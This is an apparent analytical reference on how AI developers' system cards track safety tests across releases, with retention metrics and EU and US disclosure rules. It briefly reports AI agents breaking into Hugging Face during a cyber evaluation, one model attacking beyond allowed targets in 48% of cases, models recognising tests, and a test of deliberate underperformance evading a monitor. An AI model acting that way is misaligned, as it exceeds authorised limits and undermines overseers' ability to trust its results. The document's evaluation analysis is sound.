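Developers have also added tests. OpenAI's August tests for users under 18 cover six subjects, including eating disorders, emotional reliance and dangerous challenges. OpenAI also ran them on three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the first published results included a comparison. On eating disorders, Sol gave appropriate responses 80.8% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the June update. But OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences, which suggests the tests contain few independent cases and can detect only large changes.

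OpenAI repeated the under-18 tests on Astra a month later and said it had switched on its protections for younger users. The August card does not specify whether they were on, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

Coverage of *alignment*, whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, grew much more. The August card has no section on alignment, but OpenAI introduced a new set of alignment tests with Astra. In one test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

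OpenAI designed another test because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Sol's result shows that the test can detect the problem, whereas a score of 0% for Astra alone could have meant that the test was too easy. But OpenAI cautions that finding no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested.

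Google expanded its reporting further with Argon, which has a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz quotes Google as describing three new assessments: how far AI has automated AI research inside Google DeepMind, how likely its models are to escape human control, and how well aligned they are. Google says the reason is that capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks responsibly requires more transparency.

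A longer report is not necessarily more informative. Mowshowitz welcomes the report's length but says he often could not work out what the scores meant. He also observes that developers increasingly make "holistic" assessments, in which they run a variety of tests and judge the results as a whole. These assessments can account for evidence that a fixed cut-off would miss, but they are harder to compare between releases because developers can change how much weight they give each test without dropping any tests.

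Some new tests measure how useful a model is rather than how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents results on GDPval v2, a new version of the company's test of professional work, and on LifeVal, a recent test of difficult everyday tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2. Customers learn more about a model from such tests, but a reader who counts them as safety tests will overestimate how much safety coverage has grown.

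### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Replacing a test is justified if the old one is saturated or seriously faulty and the new one measures the same ability. The change loses information if the new test measures something else or if nobody can relate its scores to the old ones. Developers can relate the two sets of scores by running both tests on at least one model.

OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026. It had already published Astra's results on the original versions, and it added Astra's results on the updated versions in an appendix on two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Readers can therefore use Astra's results to relate scores on the old versions to scores on the new ones.

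Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol fails 10% of an old test and Astra fails 4%. On a new test, Astra fails 12% and GPT-6 Sol fails 8%. If both tests rank models the same way, GPT-6 Sol is the safest of the three, even though its 8% is higher than Astra's old 4%. If GPT-6 Sol instead failed 20% of the new test, it would be less safe than Astra, but readers could not tell how it compared with GPT-5.6 Sol without converting scores from one test to the other.

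In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, Google DeepMind lists scores for four models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents. Without this overlap, a reader who saw 78.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash on the old version and 14.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the new one might think the newer model was far worse.

If we assume that scores on both versions follow S-shaped curves of equal steepness, as in the formula behind capability indices, the new version should lower every model's log-odds by the same amount:

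$$\Delta = \ln\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{1-s_{\text{old}}} - \ln\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{1-s_{\text{new}}}$$

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.0% | 5.4% | 4.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.4% | 14.6% | 3.18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8% | 14.9% | 3.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4% | 20.8% | 3.27 |

Both versions put the four models in the same order, which is some evidence that they measure similar abilities. But Δ differs between models. Suppose an older model scored 70% on version 2.1 and its developer withdrew it before version 3.0 came out. We would estimate its score on version 3.0 at about 9% using Claude Sonnet 5 as the link, or about 4% using Gemini 3.6 Flash.

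Running one model on both versions of a test is enough to show that a lower score comes from the new version being harder, but not to convert scores precisely between versions. Developers can make the conversion more reliable by running several models of different strength on both versions, with the same tools and reasoning effort. They have to do this while they can still run the older models.

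## Counting coverage across releases

Developers usually explain changes to their tests one at a time, so a reader can accept every explanation and still miss how much has changed overall. The reader can see the overall change by counting the tests in successive system cards, but the result depends heavily on which tests they treat as the same.

### Turning system cards into a table

The basic record is a table with a column for each release and a row for each test. Each cell shows whether the developer measured the result, carried it over from another model, estimated it, or gave no result (*absent*).

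A release with several models needs a column for each model, because developers often test the largest one more thoroughly than the others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the three models the company released in July 2026. Four of its rows are enough to show every kind of cell.

| Test or estimate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Measured | Measured | Measured |
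| Control over its own written reasoning (CoT-Control) | Measured | Measured | Absent |
| Rate of disallowed replies in real use | Estimated | Absent | Absent |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in hardened software (VulnLMP) | Measured | Carried over | Carried over |

The estimate in the third row comes from a simulation that OpenAI ran only for Sol. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and used an automated grader to label the results. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would violate its harassment policy.

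VulnLMP gives a model the source code of widely used software and lets it search for exploitable flaws, sometimes for days. OpenAI describes running it on Sol. It found that Sol was below the Critical level, and applied that finding to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on proxies such as the capture-the-flag challenges. Terra's cell is doubtful, though, because OpenAI writes in the card's opening summary that both Sol and Terra failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets in its testing. This suggests that it ran some test of this kind on Terra too.

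OpenAI lists six cyber tests in the card and reports results for the whole family on five of them, so Luna's cyber coverage is 83% by a simple count. But the missing test, VulnLMP, is the only one OpenAI lists under Critical, the highest threshold, which leaves Luna with no measured result at that level. A coverage table should record the threshold each test is listed under, so that readers can count coverage separately for each threshold.

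#### Rules for filling in the cells

Two people can read the same cards and arrive at different tables unless they agree on some rules first.

People counting coverage across releases need to specify which dated version of each card they used, because developers edit cards after publishing them. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July and added results from GPT-Red on 3 August. Someone who filled in a coverage table in July would have marked the GPT-Red test absent.

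Anyone counting coverage across releases should match tests by content, since names are unreliable. OpenAI renamed its "violence" test "gore" without changing it, so that row continues. The capture-the-flag row kept its name but recurs in a changed form, because OpenAI replaced the challenges with 63 harder ones, chosen because GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved them. The old "hate" and "harassment" rows also recur in a changed form, since OpenAI merged them into one test to remove overlaps.

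The purpose of a test matters as well. OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench, a software engineering test, from its self-improvement tests with GPT-5.6. Two months later, OpenAI used it in the GPT-6 Astra card to test whether Astra could deliberately do badly without a monitor noticing. Someone who searched the Astra card for "Monorepo-Bench" would find it and could wrongly conclude that OpenAI was still using it to measure self-improvement.

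Tests by outside organisations belong in separate rows. OpenAI lists seven biology tests of its own for GPT-5.6, and the non-profit SecureBio ran at least six more on Sol. Including SecureBio's tests would nearly double the total, although one of them may largely repeat a virology test that OpenAI built from SecureBio's questions.

Finally, the table has to come from the cards themselves, because journalists report selected results and a test they don't mention may still have been run. In the launch coverage of GPT-6 Astra, The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* gives the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives its score on the similar ExploitGym. Both tests are among the six for GPT-5.6. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most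 intelligent and aligned model'* also reports a result on SRE-Bench, which is not one of the six. From these articles alone, anywhere from two to all six of the earlier tests could have recurred. Commentaries are selective too. Mowshowitz says in his GPT-6.2 review that he tried to skip whatever looked as expected.

### Retention and comparable retention

Two measures summarise the change from one column to the next. *Retention* is the share of the previous release's tests that recur in the new one. *Comparable retention* is the share that recur unchanged, with the same questions, scoring and conditions. If P is the set of tests in the previous card, N the set in the new card, and U the tests that are in both and unchanged, then:

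$$\text{retention} = \frac{|P \cap N|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{comparable retention} = \frac{|U|}{|P|}$$

Suppose a card grows from 20 tests to 22. Only 12 of the original 20 recur, and 4 of those have a new grader. Retention is 12/20, or 60%, and comparable retention, which excludes the 4 tests with a new grader, is 8/20, or 40%. The 10% increase in the total doesn't show that the developer dropped 8 tests, added 10 and changed the grader for 4. Only 8 of the 22 tests in the new card have a comparable earlier score.

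Both measures use the previous card as the denominator so that adding new tests cannot raise them. If a developer drops eight tests and adds ten, the table shows its wider coverage as new rows, but the new tests do not replace the record of the eight. Only measured cells count as recurring. If a developer carries over an old result, the row continues in the table, but the test does not count as recurring.

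Small losses at each release can add up to a large one. If a developer keeps 80% of its tests unchanged at each release, and drops or changes old and new tests at the same rate, about 33% (0.8⁵) of the original tests remain unchanged after five releases. More of them remain if the developer mostly replaces recent additions. When following a developer for more than a year, it therefore helps to also calculate retention against one fixed earlier release.

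A developer may also drop a test for one model and bring it back for the next. A table that omits the later release would wrongly show the test as discontinued. Minor releases therefore need a column, such as the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI covered in a separate system card.

### OpenAI's biology tests from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra

The table below is this reference's own count of the biological tests that OpenAI ran itself for two successive flagship releases, in July and September 2026. A test counts as unchanged if OpenAI describes the same task in the cards for both releases and gives no sign that its questions or scoring changed.

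| Test | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *High level* | | | |
| Virology troubleshooting | Measured (350 questions) | Measured (322 questions) | Changed |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (fixing errors in published lab protocols) | Measured | Measured | Unchanged |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Measured | Measured | Unchanged |
| TroubleshootingBench (fixing errors in unpublished protocols) | Measured | Measured | Unchanged, doubtful |
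| *Critical level* | | | |
| Packaging of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy | Measured | Measured | Unchanged, doubtful |
| Picking the protein that binds to a target | Measured | Measured for the last time | Unchanged, doubtful |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | Measured | Measured for the last time | Unchanged, doubtful |
| Effects of mutations on the protein SHP2 | Absent | Measured | New |
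| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | Absent | Measured | New |
| Joint evolution of bacterial viruses and plasmids | Absent | Measured | New |

All seven earlier tests appear again, so retention is 100%. Comparable retention is 6/7, or 86%, because the virology test lost 28 questions. The number of tests rose from seven to ten.

These figures look very good, and they partly reflect a generous counting rule. OpenAI is retiring two of the three older Critical tests, and reported them once more to share what it had learned. Its conclusion that Astra is below the Critical level in biology rests on the four others. The result is quite different if the count includes only the tests that OpenAI used for its verdict:

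| What the count includes | Retention | Comparable retention |
|---|---|---|
| Every test with a published result | 7 of 7 (100%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Only tests used for the verdict | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Only tests used for the Critical verdict | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Each row is useful for a different question. The first is suited to comparing Astra with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI's final run of the retiring tests produced scores for both models. To judge whether the two Critical verdicts mean the same thing, the last row is more useful, and only one test supports both verdicts.

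Four cells are doubtful because the match relies on the names and short descriptions in OpenAI's two overview tables, which might not show a new dataset or grader. If all four tests had changed, comparable retention would fall from 6/7 (86%) to 2/7 (29%). With only seven tests, reclassifying one changes the result by 14 points, so the fractions are more informative than the percentages.

#### Whether 28 questions matter

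The virology test counts as changed because it uses a new question set, though it still tests the same skill and the pass mark is still 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Sol scored 55.5% on the old set and Astra scored 55.8% on the new one. This looks like no progress, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the sets differ.

But the missing questions could hide a real difference. Sol's score corresponds to about 194 correct answers out of 350. If the 322 questions all come from the old set, Sol's score on them could be anywhere from 52% (166/322, if it answered all 28 removed questions correctly) to 60% (194/322, if it failed all 28). Astra could therefore be about 4 points better than Sol on the shared questions, or nearly 5 points worse. The truth is probably closer to the middle, but the published scores don't establish that the two models are equal.

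The change makes no difference for the threshold, since both models are far above 31% in every case. A coder can reasonably treat a test as unchanged for one purpose and changed for another, as long as the table shows the change.

#### Self-improvement tests in the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI made a larger change to its self-improvement tests when it released GPT-5.6. It removed Monorepo-Bench because it was becoming saturated, and a set of questions called OPQA because some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. It kept MLE-Bench, in which models enter machine-learning competitions, but replaced the weaker tasks, allowed up to three trial submissions per task and introduced a new scoring method.

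Only one of these three older tests recurs, and it has changed, so retention among them is 33% and comparable retention is zero. Readers can still make some comparisons with earlier models, because OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on several tests in the revised set. It reports that Sol improved on GPT-5.5 in debugging research experiments, training a small language model and fine-tuning existing ones.

Readers usually want to compare models, but retention measures track tests, so they miss the link created when a developer also reports an older model's score on a new test. Another mark in the table can identify these tests. A release with low retention but many such links can be easier to interpret than one that repeats every old test after those tests have become saturated.

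### What larger counts have found

Two groups of researchers have counted what developers publish in much larger samples than the table above. Both used broader categories than individual risk tests, so their results give context for the table but can't replace it.

#### Social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 sources that appeared after a release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties such as universities and non-profits, 13 came from the developers themselves, and in the other 18 a developer reported on its own models as well as other companies'.

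The researchers used a standardised scheme to score how each source covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, differences in performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and content moderation. They found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time in key areas, including environmental impact and bias. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and performance differences more broadly and rigorously.

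Part of the difference in coverage between developers and third parties comes from how the researchers found their sources. They included developers' release reports whether or not these discussed social impacts, but they found third-party papers by searching for social impact evaluations, so those papers would naturally cover the subject better. Third-party coverage is also broad only across all the sources combined, and any single model may have received little outside evaluation.

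The reported decline is more directly relevant to coverage drift. Scores across a whole sample can decline because developers report less than they used to, or because newer developers who never reported much make up a growing share of the sample. Reuel and colleagues published their scores with each model's developer and year, so others can distinguish between these explanations by following one developer at a time, as retention does.

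Third parties can't fill every gap. They can test a finished model for bias, but only its developer can authoritatively report where the training data came from, what the training cost, what infrastructure it used and who moderated the content. The researchers interviewed developers and learned that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help a product win customers or a regulation requires them. This suggests that developers can stop covering a subject in their release reports without anyone deciding that it no longer matters.

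The study provides little information about dangerous capabilities. Its numerical analysis mostly excludes evaluations that developers ran with bodies such as AISI and METR, because these focus on other subjects, such as biosecurity.

#### Benchmarks in launch announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025, 231 benchmarks in total. Developers mentioned no benchmarks in 27 of the announcements.

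Most of the benchmarks (63.2%, or about 146) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% (about 89) appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond and two tests of programming and mathematics. Tests involving mathematics accounted for 41.7% of the mentions of the 15 most popular benchmarks.

Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on the story they were telling about a model, so the researchers sorted benchmarks by what the benchmarks' creators claimed to measure. They conclude that developers now use benchmarks in announcements more as a flexible way to tell a story of progress than as standard measurements.

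The figure for single appearances is the study's closest measure of turnover, but it probably overstates turnover. A benchmark that a developer first used in December 2025 had almost no time to recur that year. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio and video, and a developer has no reason to repeat an image benchmark when it launches a text model. Calculating retention would require comparing each model with its own predecessor.

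The study could understate change because Baack and colleagues combined variants of a benchmark under one name unless a variant used a fundamentally different test. This makes sense for measuring popularity, but it would hide smaller scoring changes that affect comparable retention.

The study covers one year and leaves out model cards, so it can't show whether developers' choices became less consistent over time or how they report safety tests. It does show that launch announcements are a poor basis for comparing developers, because two companies usually highlight different tests.

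### What the counts leave out

An empty cell means that the developer published no result, but it may still have run the test. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report containing details that could help attackers. It also shares its scenarios for new biological threats only with selected outside parties. Someone with access to the internal report might be able to fill in some of the empty cells. A coverage table measures what the public can check, so a low retention figure is a reason to ask the developer whether it ran the missing tests.

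The measures also don't account for the quality of the tests. A developer could reach 100% comparable retention by repeating the same saturated tests for every release. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 High in biology because it scored above the cut-offs on three of four tests, but thinks two of those three may have become saturated. All four tests were used again for Astra. Removing OPQA lowered retention, even though its unsolvable problems were making the results harder to interpret.

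An unchanged test can become less informative because the model has changed. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which has 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63.3%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises that to 90.0%, so Astra must have refused about 16 questions. The cut-off is 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra gave 38, so it has the knowledge to reach the cut-off only if it could have correctly answered at least 10 of the questions it refused. OpenAI takes the cautious choice and treats the result as above the cut-off. The table lists the test only as "measured" for Astra, as it did for GPT-5.6.

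A count also can't show whether a dropped test still mattered. Dropping one of 20 tests lowers retention by the same amount whether it was a redundant quiz or the only check on a severe risk. Weighting the tests by importance would help, but people would disagree about the weights, and a single weighted score would hide the disagreement. It is more useful to list the dropped tests by name and note whether any remaining test covers the same ability at the same threshold.

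#### Why page counts are misleading

The length of a system card is easy to measure, but it can overstate growth in evaluation coverage. OpenAI's system cards grew by 81% between July and September 2026, from about 137,000 characters for GPT-5.6 to about 248,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Over the same period, the number of OpenAI's own biology tests rose by 43%, and the number it used for its verdicts rose by 14%, from seven to eight.

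In late September, OpenAI added appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a product called dots, so some of the extra length is not about Astra. Much of the rest is useful, such as the long discussion of whether monitors can still follow Astra's reasoning, but it contains no information about biology coverage.

A card can also get longer when it covers less, for example if a developer drops a test and adds three paragraphs explaining why. Replacing pages of description with a compact table of scores makes a card shorter but easier to check.

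## What laws and company policies require developers to disclose

A developer that leaves a cell of the coverage table empty may or may not owe anyone an explanation. It depends on where the company offers the model, how large the company is and what it has promised in its own safety policy. Five questions make the rules comparable:

1. Must the developer test a new or updated model?
2. May it use a related model's result instead?
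3. If so, must it justify doing so?
4. Must it state what has changed since its last report?
5. Who sees the answers?

### Whom the EU rules cover

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Commission.

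Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. A company that has not signed must still fulfil the duties in the Act, but has to show in another way that it does. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

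The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reprinted in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one, so that the duties continue to apply only to the most advanced models.

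### When the Code requires tests

Under the Code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. This includes evaluations for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that has signed the Code must therefore keep assessing manipulation for the EU even if its own policy no longer covers it. OpenAI's policy has not covered manipulation since April 2025.

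The Code requires developers to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, but it does not list specific tests. Developers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as people who might misuse it could. Evaluation teams should also get enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

Between full assessments, developers must run *lighter-touch evaluations*, such as automated tests, which do not have to meet the same standards. Each company decides when to run them, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute, and must justify its choice. If these tests or user reports suggest that something has changed, the company must look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

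A developer must also repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more computing at the time of use. The last would cover a "pro" setting. Developers must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their safety case. A company that based its case on the model having no access to a terminal, as OpenAI partly did for Operator, would have to reassess the model before connecting it to one.

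#### Forecasts are required too, but as an addition to testing

The Code is unusual in requiring estimates of future models' capabilities. Signatories divide each main risk into tiers of capability, much like the capability thresholds in their own policies. They must then estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys or forecasts made with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions.

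For example, if OpenAI used its Preparedness levels as tiers, then before November 2026 it would have had to forecast when one of its models would reach High in self-improvement. Now that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level, the forecast would have to be about Critical. The regulator can check such forecasts against later models, unlike a statement that the current model is below the threshold.

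These estimates do not replace tests of a finished model. The Code lists forecasts of general trends under "model-independent information", which developers collect in addition to running evaluations. It also requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose forecasts had repeatedly been too low would therefore need a larger margin.

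### Treating a model as "similarly safe"

The Code lets developers reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". It also has a more formal way to carry results over, which exempts a model from some duties if it is *similarly safe or safer* than another model, called the *safe reference model*. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and is on file with the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to doubt that it is safe. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon can still count as safe, and so serve as the reference, if its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

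The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

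Copies of the Code differ in the wording of the second condition. The PDF dated 10 July 2025 only requires the benchmarks to be "relevant", while the Future of Life Institute's online edition requires them to measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. In its system card, OpenAI treated the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol as similarly safe for self-improvement based on general tests alone. The online wording would also have required at least a quick test of AI research ability. The PDF wording is more open to interpretation, though it is hard to see how a benchmark could be relevant to a risk if it measures nothing related to it.

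The conditions work well for smaller models of the same generation. OpenAI's cybersecurity evidence for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna is that they are smaller than Sol and have lower proxy scores. This is the kind of evidence the Code calls for, as long as OpenAI also checked for other differences.

These rules work less well for a long series of small updates, because a similarly safe model can apparently become the reference for the next one, provided it has undergone its own assessment and the AI Office has the report. The required safety margin reduces but does not remove the danger that minor gains add up. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another one or fulfil all the duties from which the newer model was exempt.

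A developer does not need outside evaluators for a risk on which its model is similarly safe. If the model is similarly safe on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates described below and the published summary. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and presents it as one way the Code concentrates on the most advanced models.

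### What the AI Office gets and what the public gets

Developers explain all this in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explain how the developer elicited and scored them. It must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer that treats a model as similarly safe must show that the model meets each condition.

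The public gets far less.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | High-level description |
| Reasons for treating a model as similarly safe | Full justification | No summary required |
| The company's safety framework, including forecasts | Complete text | Summary |
| Changes to a model's report | Updated report with a log of changes | Summary of the update |
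| Deadline | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | None stated |

Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls for more guidance on when to publish summaries and what to include. Without that guidance, a developer could follow the Code and still publish its results long after people have begun using the model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

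#### The log of changes stops at the next model

Each time a developer updates a Model Report, it has to add a log of how and why the report changed. If the developer released an updated model and removed a biology test from the report, it would have to explain the removal to the AI Office.

When the developer releases a new model, though, it writes a new report, and the Code does not require it to log what changed from the old one. The developer has to describe how the new model differs from its other models, but not how the tests differ. OpenAI would therefore have to log a change in tests between the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 if it updated the GPT-5.6 report, but not a change between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office could still find a dropped test by comparing the two models' reports, since both have to contain all the relevant results.

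For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. This limits how much small changes to a model can add up between reports, but the deadline doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about two months and on to GPT-6.2 in less than three, so it may rarely reach the deadline.

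### The three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most advanced AI models, which they call frontier models. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits. By December 2026, only California's law was in force.

All three laws are about *catastrophic risk*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Tests of social bias or of advice on eating disorders would fall outside this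 definition, so developers can drop them and still meet the requirements of these laws.

#### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, some duties apply to every developer of such a model, and others apply only to *large* developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

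Every developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The basic report includes facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. They may redact trade secrets and other sensitive information.

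The law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains. It does not list specific tests that developers have to run. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risk, the law requires it to do so. If it promises only to assess the risk "as appropriate", it can probably comply by using a result from an older model.

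SB 53 does not require developers to disclose that they have dropped a test. It does require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would reveal the removal of a whole risk category, such as persuasion, which OpenAI removed, but not the removal of one biology test that the framework never named. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break this rule by claiming to have tested a model when it had only tested the predecessor, but probably not by leaving the test out.

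The law does not define "substantially modified", so developers have to decide for themselves whether an update needs a new report. For example, OpenAI published a system card for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but it is not clear that it had to.

California's government receives some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). This covers a gap in release reports, since a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. But developers only have to summarise assessments they have made, and the state receives far less than the full set of results that the EU gets.

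In the findings of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law much more closely.

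*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so a company based elsewhere is still covered if New Yorkers use its model. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, gives the same threshold as California's, 10²⁶ operations. As in California, large developers have more duties, which Davis Polk writes include publishing and following a safety framework.

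The most important difference for evaluation coverage may be the regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act as well as enforce it. The act does not appear to require developers to report dropped tests, but the department might be able to add that requirement without a new law. California has no equivalent regulator and relies on its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

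#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the same kinds of duty as in California: developers must publish a framework, update it every year, and release a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. The summary lists no duty to compare a report with the previous one.

The Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the framework duty for large developers start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the three laws together to work as a national standard, because developers offer the same models in every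 state.

The law firm Cooley (2026), in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, sees the audits as a move from transparency to verification. An auditor with access to internal records can find out whether a test missing from a report was never run or was run but not published, which an outside reader can't. But how much the auditor can verify depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If the framework names four required biology tests, the auditor can check that the company ran all four, but if it requires only "appropriate" tests and the company ran two, the auditor has to judge the company's reasons for considering those two appropriate.

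### What the companies' own policies add

California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks has legal force there. Companies have revised their main policies at different times. In a comparison with the EU Code, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since replaced its policy with one that took effect in February 2026.

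OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not cover. It also applies to smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. If OpenAI thinks an update has no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, it can therefore rely on earlier results. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. Publishing the scope comes close to disclosing coverage, but OpenAI does not promise to list what it tested last time and did not test again.

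Google DeepMind's framework requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model to the public. Later versions need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. In 2025, a Google spokesperson described a similar plan for one report "per model family", although Google has since published separate severe-risk judgements for models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. The framework sets no deadline for publishing results.

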